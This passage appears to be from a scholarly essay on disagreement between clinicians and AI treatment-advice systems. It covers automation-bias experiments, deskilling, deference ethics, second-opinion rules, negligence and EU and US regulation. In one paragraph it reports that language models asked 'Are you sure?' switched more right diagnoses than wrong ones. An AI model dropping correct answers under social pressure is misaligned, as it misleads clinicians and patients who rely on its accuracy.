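Other experiments show how strongly wrong advice can affect specialists. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each scan. It was correct for the first ten scans, which let the radiologists build some trust in it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of scans they rated correctly.

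| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, the most experienced group of radiologists averaged more than 15 years of work, and wrong suggestions still cut their accuracy almost by half. The published results compare scans with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well the same radiologists would have done without suggestions. Some of the 12 scans may have been harder than the rest, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists.

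Philipp Tschandl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Good AI support helped clinicians, especially those with less expertise, but faulty support misled clinicians at every level of expertise.

Unlike those two experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. The researchers gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including a chest X-ray, and asked about three possible causes. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations, which for the biased models marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

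| Support | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

This study is close to an ideal test because it varied both the quality of the advice and the presence of an explanation. Accuracy was higher with heat maps for both good and bad advice, but they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. Most of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have recognised an odd heat map as a warning. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* likewise concludes from randomised studies of written cases that explanations did not fully prevent the harm from biased AI.

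These experiments concern diagnosis, but the researchers who tested the AI Clinician's explanations cite a similar result for treatment. In a study of a system that recommended psychiatric drugs, explanations failed to protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

### Doctors who improved on bad advice

The largest recent experiment on treatment advice had more encouraging results, although it compared different forms of advice instead of adding explanations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, compared each patient with similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. In off-policy evaluation, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors'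 decisions. The advantage disappeared for the patients doctors are most likely to want help with: those with abnormal results in several organ systems, and those whose reasonable treatment options differed widely.

The researchers then gave complex cases of this kind to 228 American critical care physicians and randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice. Each physician had no advice for one case. Experts had scored each treatment option, so the researchers could also calculate how physicians would have done by always following the advice.

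| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for independent judgement. None of the three forms of advice was significantly better than no advice.

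The physicians chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent when they had no advice. Poor advice raised this rate about as much as good advice did, which is over-reliance by the two-by-two test. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug with a little less fluid, which was often the best option. The researchers call this advice adaptation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* had earlier described intensive care clinicians as negotiating with a system's recommendations, and some ARCliDS users similarly chose their own dose after looking at the curves.

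Adapting poor advice works only if the advice is nearly right. Adjusting an extreme overdose by one step would still leave an overdose. The experiment had only six cases, so it may be partly luck that a better treatment was so often one step away from the recommended one. The finding does show that the two-by-two test is too crude for doses, because a doctor can partly follow a recommendation.

The physicians who saw several options were less able to tell good advice from poor. One complained about getting "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Those who saw a list of treatments to avoid sometimes gave up a good treatment because it was on the list. More information about the algorithm's ranking evidently drew the physicians' attention away from the patient, and a detailed explanation could do the same.

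### Why the results differ

Doctors can check some explanations more fully than others. A dermatologist who reads that a lesion has thick branched lines can check the outlined area for them. An intensive care doctor who reads that blood pressure influenced the recommended dose can confirm that the pressure is low, but this does not show that the dose is right. Most explanations of a cancer dosing policy would be of the second kind. An oncologist can verify that a tumour has shrunk by 30 per cent, but not that this makes 3 Gy better than 2 Gy. This difference may explain why the 2025 melanoma study found a benefit and the sepsis study did not, though Jabbour's clinicians had heat maps they could check and mostly did not benefit from them.

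Doctors can also check some statements in written reasoning against the scan. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to no support, a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with the model's chain of thought. An earlier preprint reported the highest accuracy in the chain-of-thought group. Practice can't explain the difference, because each physician saw only one format. But higher average accuracy could again come from greater trust in a model that is usually right.

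Researchers can test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation by replacing it with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small trial in which researchers kept the recommended insulin dose for ten cases but shuffled the list of reasons, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose equally often with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the explanation isn't affecting their decisions. Ten cases are too few to settle this, but the method would suit a cancer dosing system because it doesn't require anyone to know the right dose.

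Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* describes the same tendency in skin cancer experiments, where experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they were confident. In the 2024 melanoma study, the most experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while those who rarely examined lesions with a dermatoscope did better without them. The 2025 study found no such pattern, possibly because it measured experience by years in the job instead of how often clinicians used a dermatoscope. Years of experience also made no clear difference in the sepsis experiments. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which had only ten participants, the more experienced clinicians followed the system more, including when it was wrong. The wrong predictions there tended to concern borderline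 patients, for whom long experience with the disease may not have made the right decision clear.

Doctors in the simulated ward spent more than five minutes on each patient and had no deadline. Doctors who prescribed on a computer for the AI Clinician study took about 80 seconds per patient, and the physicians in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds. None of these studies varied the time available, so its effect is unknown, but doctors in a busy clinic probably wouldn't read four explanations more carefully than volunteers who had no other duties.

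Doctors may be better at rejecting wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. In the simulated ward, doctors chose a dose before they saw the advice, and they stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw the suggestion as they read each scan, and they accepted most of the wrong ones. A doctor who has already chosen a dose can compare it with the recommendation. But the unsafe doses were also much more extreme than a wrong BI-RADS category, so the order may not explain the difference. A fair comparison would show the same wrong advice to two groups and ask only one to decide first.

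The 2025 review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that explanations had less consistent effects than whether the advice was correct and how clinicians already felt about AI. Only five of the studies it reviewed measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, so most could not show why an explanation had helped or failed.

### Can experts keep the skill to disagree?

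Clinicians can reject wrong advice only if they can still make the decision without the system. All the experiments above tested doctors who had trained without it, and none followed those doctors through years of using it.

A study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that such skill may fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to highlight growths on the live video. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points,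 so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Critics have pointed to other explanations. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so the patients may have differed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of procedures, also below the earlier rate, which gives some support to this criticism. Lost skill could explain why doctors did worse without the software, but it is a less natural explanation for why they did worse with it. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, although they could have become less vigilant in that time.

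The study is therefore weak evidence of how much skill doctors will lose, but it is a reason to measure their skill after a hospital introduces such a system. Measuring skill would be harder in cancer treatment, because an oncology department has no count of well-chosen doses comparable to an endoscopy unit's monthly count of adenomas.

Doctors might also fail to notice when a system they rely on is wrong. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms: Physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions* (2026), physicians deciding whether to give a treatment had trouble learning from evidence that contradicted the AI's advice. The researchers did not tell the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and think many probably assumed it had. The task was also much simpler than decisions in a real clinic, with two options and little information about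 each patient. Oncologists have more information, but they may wait years to learn whether a tumour has come back.

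## Whose judgement should prevail, and who answers for the decision?

Suppose an oncologist picks the better of two treatments for 80 per cent of patients and an algorithm does so for 85 per cent. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the algorithm is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the oncologist misjudges. For 100 patients, the results look like this:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
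|---|---|---|
| Oncologist right | 68 | 12 |
| Oncologist wrong | 17 | 3 |

The oncologist and the algorithm disagree about 29 patients, and the algorithm is right about 17 of them (59 per cent). An oncologist who knew nothing else about a disputed case should therefore switch to the algorithm's choice, but switching every time would be wrong for 12 of the 29.

The answer also depends on how accurate the doctor is. A specialist who is right for 90 per cent of patients would disagree with the same algorithm about 22 patients in 100, and the algorithm would be right in only 39 per cent of those cases. Berz (2026) makes this point about the law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, arguing that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor whose decision is in question.

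### Shared mistakes and private knowledge

Doctors and algorithms may make the same mistakes, especially if the algorithm learned from those doctors' records. Suppose both are wrong about 10 patients instead of 3, while their overall accuracy stays the same. They now disagree about only 15 patients, and the algorithm is right about 10 of them, or 67 per cent. In general, the algorithm's share of the disputed cases is

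½ + (a − c)/(2D)

where *a* is the algorithm's accuracy, *c* is the clinician's accuracy and *D* is the share of patients they disagree about. The rarer the disagreements, the more a lead of five percentage points counts in each one. But agreement becomes less reassuring. With independent mistakes, the two are wrong about 4 per cent of the patients they agree on. With the shared mistakes in this example, they are wrong about 12 per cent.

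Facts that only the clinician knows have a different effect. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 are frail in a way that the oncologist can see but that is missing from the record the algorithm uses.

| | Frail patients | Other patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Oncologist right | 98 | 702 | 800 |
| Algorithm right | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Disagreements (approximate) | 60 | 248 | 308 |
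| Algorithm right when they disagree | 1% | 72% | 58% |

The overall figure has hardly changed, but it no longer describes either group. An oncologist who can see that the patient is frail should keep to the original decision, while one without this information has a stronger reason to switch than before. Asking what information the oncologist has that the algorithm lacks is therefore more useful than asking which of them is more accurate on average.

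A hospital could combine the clinician's and the algorithm's judgements instead of choosing between them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which each gives a probability to every option, and the hospital adds the probabilities and rescales them. If the oncologist is 70 per cent confident in surgery and the algorithm is 80 per cent confident in radiotherapy, the result is 45 per cent for surgery and 55 per cent for radiotherapy. Some doctors already do something similar informally. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical cancer patients and the output of a validated risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave their own judgement and the calculator equal weight, and the calculator's influence did not fall much when the two conflicted.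 Deep reinforcement learning would not fit the peer model easily, because a Q-value isn't a probability.

When the decision is a dose, nobody can measure the 80 and 85 per cent either, because nobody knows what would have happened with the other dose. The calculation shows what a hospital would have to establish before telling its oncologists to defer to the algorithm, and no one has established this for most cancer treatment systems.

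### Should the doctor defer to a proven system?

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss the main philosophical positions using an invented patient. The patient is 75 and has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of kidney disease and bleeding from the gut. Clinical guidelines don't settle the treatment. An algorithm with a good five-year record recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the patient's experienced doctor would give no drug and monitor closely.

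The argument for following the algorithm is that a doctor should believe what the best evidence supports, and a proven system's output may be the best evidence available. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a strong version to Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a doctor who meets this obligation will accept a superior system's recommendation. Bjerring and Busch also think this would damage patient-centred medicine. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may excuse departing from the recommendation, but the doctor then has to justify doing so.

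Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. As Pozzi and colleagues present this argument, the dermatologist can't easily decide how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its output. Deferring may still be reasonable, because the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That reason doesn't apply well to deep reinforcement learning. ARCliDS, for example, learned its doses from predicted outcomes, so its recommendation doesn't reflect the combined opinion of radiation oncologists.

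Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated, and that a treatment decision depends on more than accuracy. In their example, the patient is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience, and the doctor can see that she is stable. They also question the idea of authority used to justify deferring to an algorithm. On one philosophical account, an authority's statement is a reason to stop considering other evidence. An algorithm's output should not have that effect, because the doctor still has to weigh it against everything else known about the patient.

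Those who favour deferring to the algorithm can answer that doctors tend to overestimate their special knowledge of a patient. If oncologists could cite their experience every time they disagreed, the algorithm would never correct anyone. This argument works well against a vague appeal to experience, but it is much weaker against a specific fact, such as the patient's frailty, that a colleague could confirm and that the algorithm did not receive.

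The opposite rule, that the human should prevail, has wide support. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 per cent of 833 students agreed that a physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm in a treatment decision. Only 8.4 per cent agreed that the algorithm's should. Many official guidelines also require that a clinician be able to override the system. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidelines don't explain when an override is justified, so a doctor may reject good advice out of dislike. As an example of the danger from outside medicine, they cite a roller coaster accident at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that comparable cases in medicine are poorly documented.

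### An adviser that cannot discuss its reasons

When two oncologists disagree about a dose, one can ask for the other's reasons and may learn of a test result they had missed. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that this exchange is what makes disagreement between experts useful. If two equally qualified doctors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, each should become less confident and they should compare reasons. A black-box algorithm provides no reasons to compare. Without them, the doctor can't properly accept its recommendation or show where it went wrong, but still has to justify the final decision.

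Kempt and Nagel compare this to asking a respected colleague for a second opinion, only for the colleague to disagree and die before explaining why. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record. The comparison is apt, but the conclusion seems too strong. A good doctor would take the disagreement as a reason to look again, and might reasonably change the decision if the two options had been close.

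Kempt and Nagel doubt that a post-hoc explanation could supply the missing reasons. A method such as LIME lists influential variables, but the doctor must supply the medical interpretation. If the doctor assumes that a high level of a blood protein matters because it signals inflammation, the doctor has supplied that reason, and it may have nothing to do with how the network reached its recommendation.

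The best reply is that human experts are partly black boxes too. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) accept in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that a specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance often can't explain how. An oncologist asked to explain a dose may also give a plausible reason that played no part in choosing it. In that case, the doctor's account is a post-hoc explanation of unknown faithfulness, and it would be unfair to reject an algorithm because it can't give its real reasons when doctors only appear to give theirs.

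A stated reason can be useful even if it is a rationalisation. If an oncologist defends a reduced dose by saying that the patient's kidneys can't clear the drug, a colleague can check the kidney tests and the drug's properties. The reason may be sound even if something else prompted the decision. A colleague given only a Q-value of 0.63 has no such reason to check.

Hanhart and Zohar point to further differences between a colleague and an algorithm. A colleague can be questioned and held responsible. A colleague's mistakes also tend to vary from patient to patient, while a model can be wrong about a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. Finally, the model's published accuracy describes a population, but the doctor has to decide for one person. This last difference is less clear, because a doctor's track record also describes a population.

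Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked through their disagreements with the software. Those in the other two either accepted its output without scrutiny or dismissed it. The difference seems to have depended on the images. Radiologists reading a chest CT scan could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look at earlier scans, but a single X-ray of a hand gave them much less to examine. A recommended dose probably also gives an oncologist little to examine, unless the screen shows supporting information, such as the dose-response curves in ARCliDS.

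### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor in charge must get a second opinion from another physician if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts them. If the system agrees, no second opinion is needed. The rule saves the second physician's time in most cases and leaves disagreements to two people who can exchange reasons and bear responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues note that the rule could extend to treatment decisions.

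In the opening example, the rule would send 29 patients in 100 to a second oncologist. If that oncologist is also right 80 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, 91 patients in 100 would get the better treatment, compared with 85 if the hospital always followed the algorithm. But doctors who trained in the same place may share habits, and so make the same mistakes. If the second oncologist were right about only half of the disputed cases, the total would fall below 83. The second opinion has to be right in more than 59 per cent of disputed cases to beat always following the algorithm.

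Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, challenge the assumption that only disagreement needs justifying. An algorithm and a doctor can agree and both be wrong, and the doctor does not know beforehand which cases those are. Pozzi and colleagues cite the term "false confirmation" for this and warn that it can strengthen a doctor's confidence in a mistake. The numbers above support the objection, since 12 per cent of agreed decisions were wrong when the two shared mistakes. Still, a hospital with limited time for second opinions should spend most of it on disagreements, where far more of the decisions are wrong whichever side prevails. It could also review a small random sample of the cases in which doctor and algorithm agreed.

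Pozzi and colleagues also object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a blood clot in the lung may not have, and that the second doctor may recommend a third treatment. Delay is less serious in much of oncology, where a decision about next month's drug can usually wait a day, though an adjustment during a radiotherapy session can't. If the second doctor does recommend a third treatment, that doctor can at least give reasons, and tumour boards already discuss cases in which specialists differ.

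Patients differ on whether an algorithm can provide a second opinion. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study, some participants thought it could. One firmly disagreed and compared its output to heart monitor readings, which a doctor takes into account. Among the clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some experienced users of AI for melanoma detection consulted it when they were unsure, much as they would a colleague, but they disagreed about whether it was more or less expert than they were.

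### What the disagreement is about

A doctor and an algorithm can disagree even when they are equally accurate. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about which evidence to use, how to weigh it, and what is valuable. In a reinforcement learning system, these correspond roughly to the state, the predictions and the reward.

If the oncologist knows that a patient is frail and the algorithm's state has no variable for frailty, further debate about the algorithm's accuracy is pointless, and the oncologist should decide how much the frailty matters. If the oncologist and the algorithm are using the same facts but the oncologist expects more lung damage from 3 Gy per fraction than the outcome model predicts, the next step is to check the evidence behind the model's prediction, including how many similar patients it is based on. If the oncologist accepts the predicted effects but the reward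 gives less weight to lung damage than this patient would, neither recommendation rests on a factual mistake, and a second oncologist can't settle the disagreement without asking the patient.

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* similarly treats disagreement as a signal to check the inputs, the evidence, any missing features and the system's intended use, then to seek another method or opinion if the stakes justify it. It also raises the question of whose objective the system serves, since an insurer and a patient may have different goals given the same facts. Asking the system to reconsider is a poor substitute for these checks. The paper cites a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" without giving them new information. Overall diagnostic accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers than wrong ones.

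Finding out why the doctor and the system disagree can also lead to a better option than either original choice. In the blood clot example, the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners. An oncologist who prefers 2 Gy when the system recommends 3 Gy might choose 2.5 Gy. Compromise doesn't always make sense, though. There may be no treatment halfway between surgery and radiotherapy, and if the system has mistaken one patient for another, the doctor should disregard its recommendation.

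Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one standard protocol for all disagreements. They are right that the causes vary too much for a rule about whose judgement should prevail. But their conclusion gives doctors too little direction, which is their own criticism of the guidelines on overrides. A hospital could at least require doctors to identify the source of a disagreement before deciding what to do about it.

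### What to tell the patient

If the disagreement comes from the reward, the patient has the best claim to decide, because the developers chose the reward before they knew anything about the patient. The doctor can explain the choice without explaining neural networks. The doctor could say that the software recommends a higher dose because it predicts better control of the tumour, that the lower dose carries less risk to the lungs, and that the doctor prefers the lower dose because the patient's breathing is already poor. The patient can then say which risk matters more.

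It is harder for a doctor and patient to discuss a treatment when nobody knows why the software recommended it, because the doctor can report the recommendation but cannot explain it. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) examines how such untraceable recommendations affect the deliberative relationship, in which doctors and patients discuss decisions together.

Patients are badly placed to decide whether the doctor or the algorithm is making better predictions. Berz argues that they can't reasonably be asked to choose between two authorities they aren't equipped to assess. In the German survey, only 30.5 per cent of the students agreed that the patient should choose which judgement to follow. These objections apply to disputes about facts, and don't justify keeping a dispute about values from the patient or hiding that a disagreement occurred.

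In English law, a doctor must tell the patient about reasonable alternatives and about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz thinks patients should also know when an AI system plays a meaningful part in their care. If the system is known to perform worse for a group to which the patient belongs, that may be a material risk. If researchers haven't tested it on that group, the duty to tell the patient is less clear, though the patient might reasonably want to know. Cancer treatment systems trained on a few dozen people will probably be untested on a patient's group much more often than they are known to perform worse for it.

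Disagreement also gives the doctor a new reason to be open with the patient. Pozzi and colleagues argue that, if the doctor and the algorithm agree that there is a clot but differ about treating it, the doctor should tell the patient about the clot and monitor it. The same would apply if an algorithm recommended stopping a drug and the oncologist decided to continue. The patient could then report side effects knowing that stopping was an option.

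In *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology says that many of her patients have already consulted AI before an appointment and are generally comfortable hearing that a tool helped with a decision. They are also used to decisions that involve several specialists. This is one doctor's experience, and she wasn't describing patients who had learned that their doctor rejected the tool's advice.

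### Procedures for handling disagreement

Hospitals can ask clinicians to record a decision before they see the algorithm's. This preserves an independent opinion and makes disagreements visible. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) worry mainly that doctors will work backwards from the machine's answer to their own diagnosis. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has answered. Niraula and colleagues put the clinician's decision first for ARCliDS, as did the German tumour board that consulted language models.

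A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's advice may still abandon a correct decision. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a study in which trained pathologists under severe time pressure reversed some of their correct assessments after seeing wrong AI advice. Deciding first may also make doctors cling to their initial answer, so it works best when they have time to re-examine the case.

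A third reader can settle disputes, as another radiologist does in many breast screening programmes. People and algorithms often make different mistakes, which helps arbitration. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups that combined doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so the result may not carry over to treatment. An arbitrator should ideally see the evidence and both recommendations without knowing which came from the software, because one who always favours the doctor or always favours the software adds nothing to the decision.

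A system can also abstain when it is uncertain, but this helps only if the doctor does better than the algorithm on the cases it leaves. Suppose the algorithm in the opening example gives no advice for its 20 least certain patients. It would have been right about 12 of them, and it is right about 73 of the other 80. If the oncologist follows it for those 80 and is right about 16 of the remaining 20, the number of correct decisions rises from 85 to 89. If the oncologist also finds those 20 difficult and is right about only 11, the number falls to 84.

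The system must also identify difficult cases, but error bars like those in ARCliDS can be narrow even where there is too little data. Berz suggests that a screen should show whether a patient lies outside the range of the training data, and that low confidence or high risk could trigger human review. The range check is particularly useful for a treatment policy because it doesn't rely on the Q-value.

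Finally, the doctor can record a reason for each override. Hanhart and Zohar point out that the diagnostic systems they discuss are fixed once regulators clear them, so an override corrects one decision but doesn't change the system unless the hospital has a way to report the objection. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides to improve the recommendations, so that the system learns from clinicians' earlier decisions and they overrule it less often.

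Learning from clinicians' overrides could correct a reward that consistently gives too little weight to side effects. Overrides might then become less frequent, but that could also happen because clinicians have stopped resisting. Some overrides are also mistakes, and a system that learned from all of them would gradually imitate its users, including their bad habits. Recording the reasons for overrides would help developers distinguish those made because "the patient can't travel every week" from those made because "I never use this drug".

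A rule that requires a reason only for overriding the algorithm makes acceptance the easier option for a busy doctor. A simple correction, in line with Jongsma and Sand's argument for symmetry, would be to ask for a brief reason whenever the final treatment differs from the doctor's first choice or from the algorithm's. A doctor who switches to the algorithm's dose would then have to explain that decision too.

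### Negligence and the doctor's signature

Blakely argues that a physician should review and personally place every high-stakes order, because the physician's name and licence are attached to it: "If my name is on an order, it's my responsibility". Professional guidance generally takes the same view. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that this arrangement becomes ethically strained when clinicians can't realistically question what the system produces. Signing an order records who approved the treatment but doesn't help that person understand the network.

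Berz examines how English negligence law would treat disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm. A doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, provided that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Liability depends on whether the decision was reasonable, so neither a bad result nor a contrary recommendation from an algorithm proves negligence. Berz argues that doctors should face liability for rejecting an AI recommendation only if the use of the system is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can interpret the recommendation in clinical terms. Even then, a doctor could reject the recommendation for a good reason.

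Following the algorithm can also be negligent. A doctor may be at fault for using it outside its intended purpose, or for accepting an output that conflicts with other clinical evidence. Berz adds that if an opaque recommendation has serious consequences, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further.

The condition about interpretation is hard to satisfy with current methods. Berz suggests SHAP, LIME and heat maps as possible ways to connect the computation to the doctor's reasoning. But an explanation can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. A court that treated a plausible heat map as enough could therefore hold a doctor responsible for trusting or rejecting a reason the system never used. It would be safer for the court to ask whether independent tests had shown the explanation to be faithful to the network.

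The outcome of such cases may depend on records. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. Berz argues that this should apply when a hospital doesn't record an AI output or how the doctor weighed it, so that the party using a black box can't benefit from its opacity. The hospital and the developer also control things the oncologist does not, such as the choice of system, its training data and its reward. Berz would therefore place more of the burden of justification on the institutions that design, approve and endorse these systems. That seems fairer than holding whoever gave the final approval responsible for the whole decision.

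### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits. The article does not clearly require a faithful explanation of each recommendation. Berz is concerned that the transparency rules often leave out clinicians.

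Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse its output. This protects an oncologist's power to disagree but, as Pozzi and colleagues observe about such rules in general, it doesn't help the oncologist decide when to use that power.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. A system that recommends chemotherapy or radiation doses is instead high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so cancer patients ordinarily have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its role in their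 treatment.

A patient might try to rely on data protection law instead. Berz points to Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. That right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement, so the patient's claim to it would be weaker if an oncologist reviewed each recommendation and made the final choice.

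The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to such a system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European hospitals must rely mainly on device law, data protection law and national rules on negligence.

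Once the duties apply, Article 26 will require hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is a short time in oncology. If a tumour returns two years after an oncologist rejected a recommended dose, the hospital could already have deleted the log. A hospital that wanted to learn from disagreements between clinicians and the system, or to defend its decisions, would need to keep the logs for years.

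### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

In the United States, some clinical decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must use medical information to support a health professional's decision, and it must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

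A deep network that recommends chemotherapy doses would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because a list of input variables and a Q-value don't show why the network recommended one dose over another. A system that analyses scans directly would also fail the condition about images. A written rule to give a drug above a certain tumour size and pause it below that size would be more likely to qualify, if the developers also explained the evidence behind it.

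The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The 2022 version treated a single specific recommendation as a reason to regulate the software. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception often won't cover cancer dosing, where several doses may be defensible. The revision also keeps the condition that professionals must be able to review the basis of the recommendation, which a black-box dosing policy is unlikely to meet.

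The exemption gives developers a legal reason to build readable systems, which fits Rudin's argument. But exempt software can reach doctors without the FDA first reviewing its safety and effectiveness, which is a risk because even a readable rule needs to be tested on patients.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Experiments with members of the public suggest how American juries might treat disagreements between doctors and AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a drug dose. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story.

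Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not provide similar protection. This matters for deep reinforcement learning because the main reason to use it is to find treatments that differ from current practice. These results give an oncologist little reason to be confident that rejecting an unusual dose and following the guidelines would protect them from blame.

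Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a different kind of disagreement. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about bleeding in the brain, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleeding and 73 per cent when the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes made them less likely to blame the radiologist.

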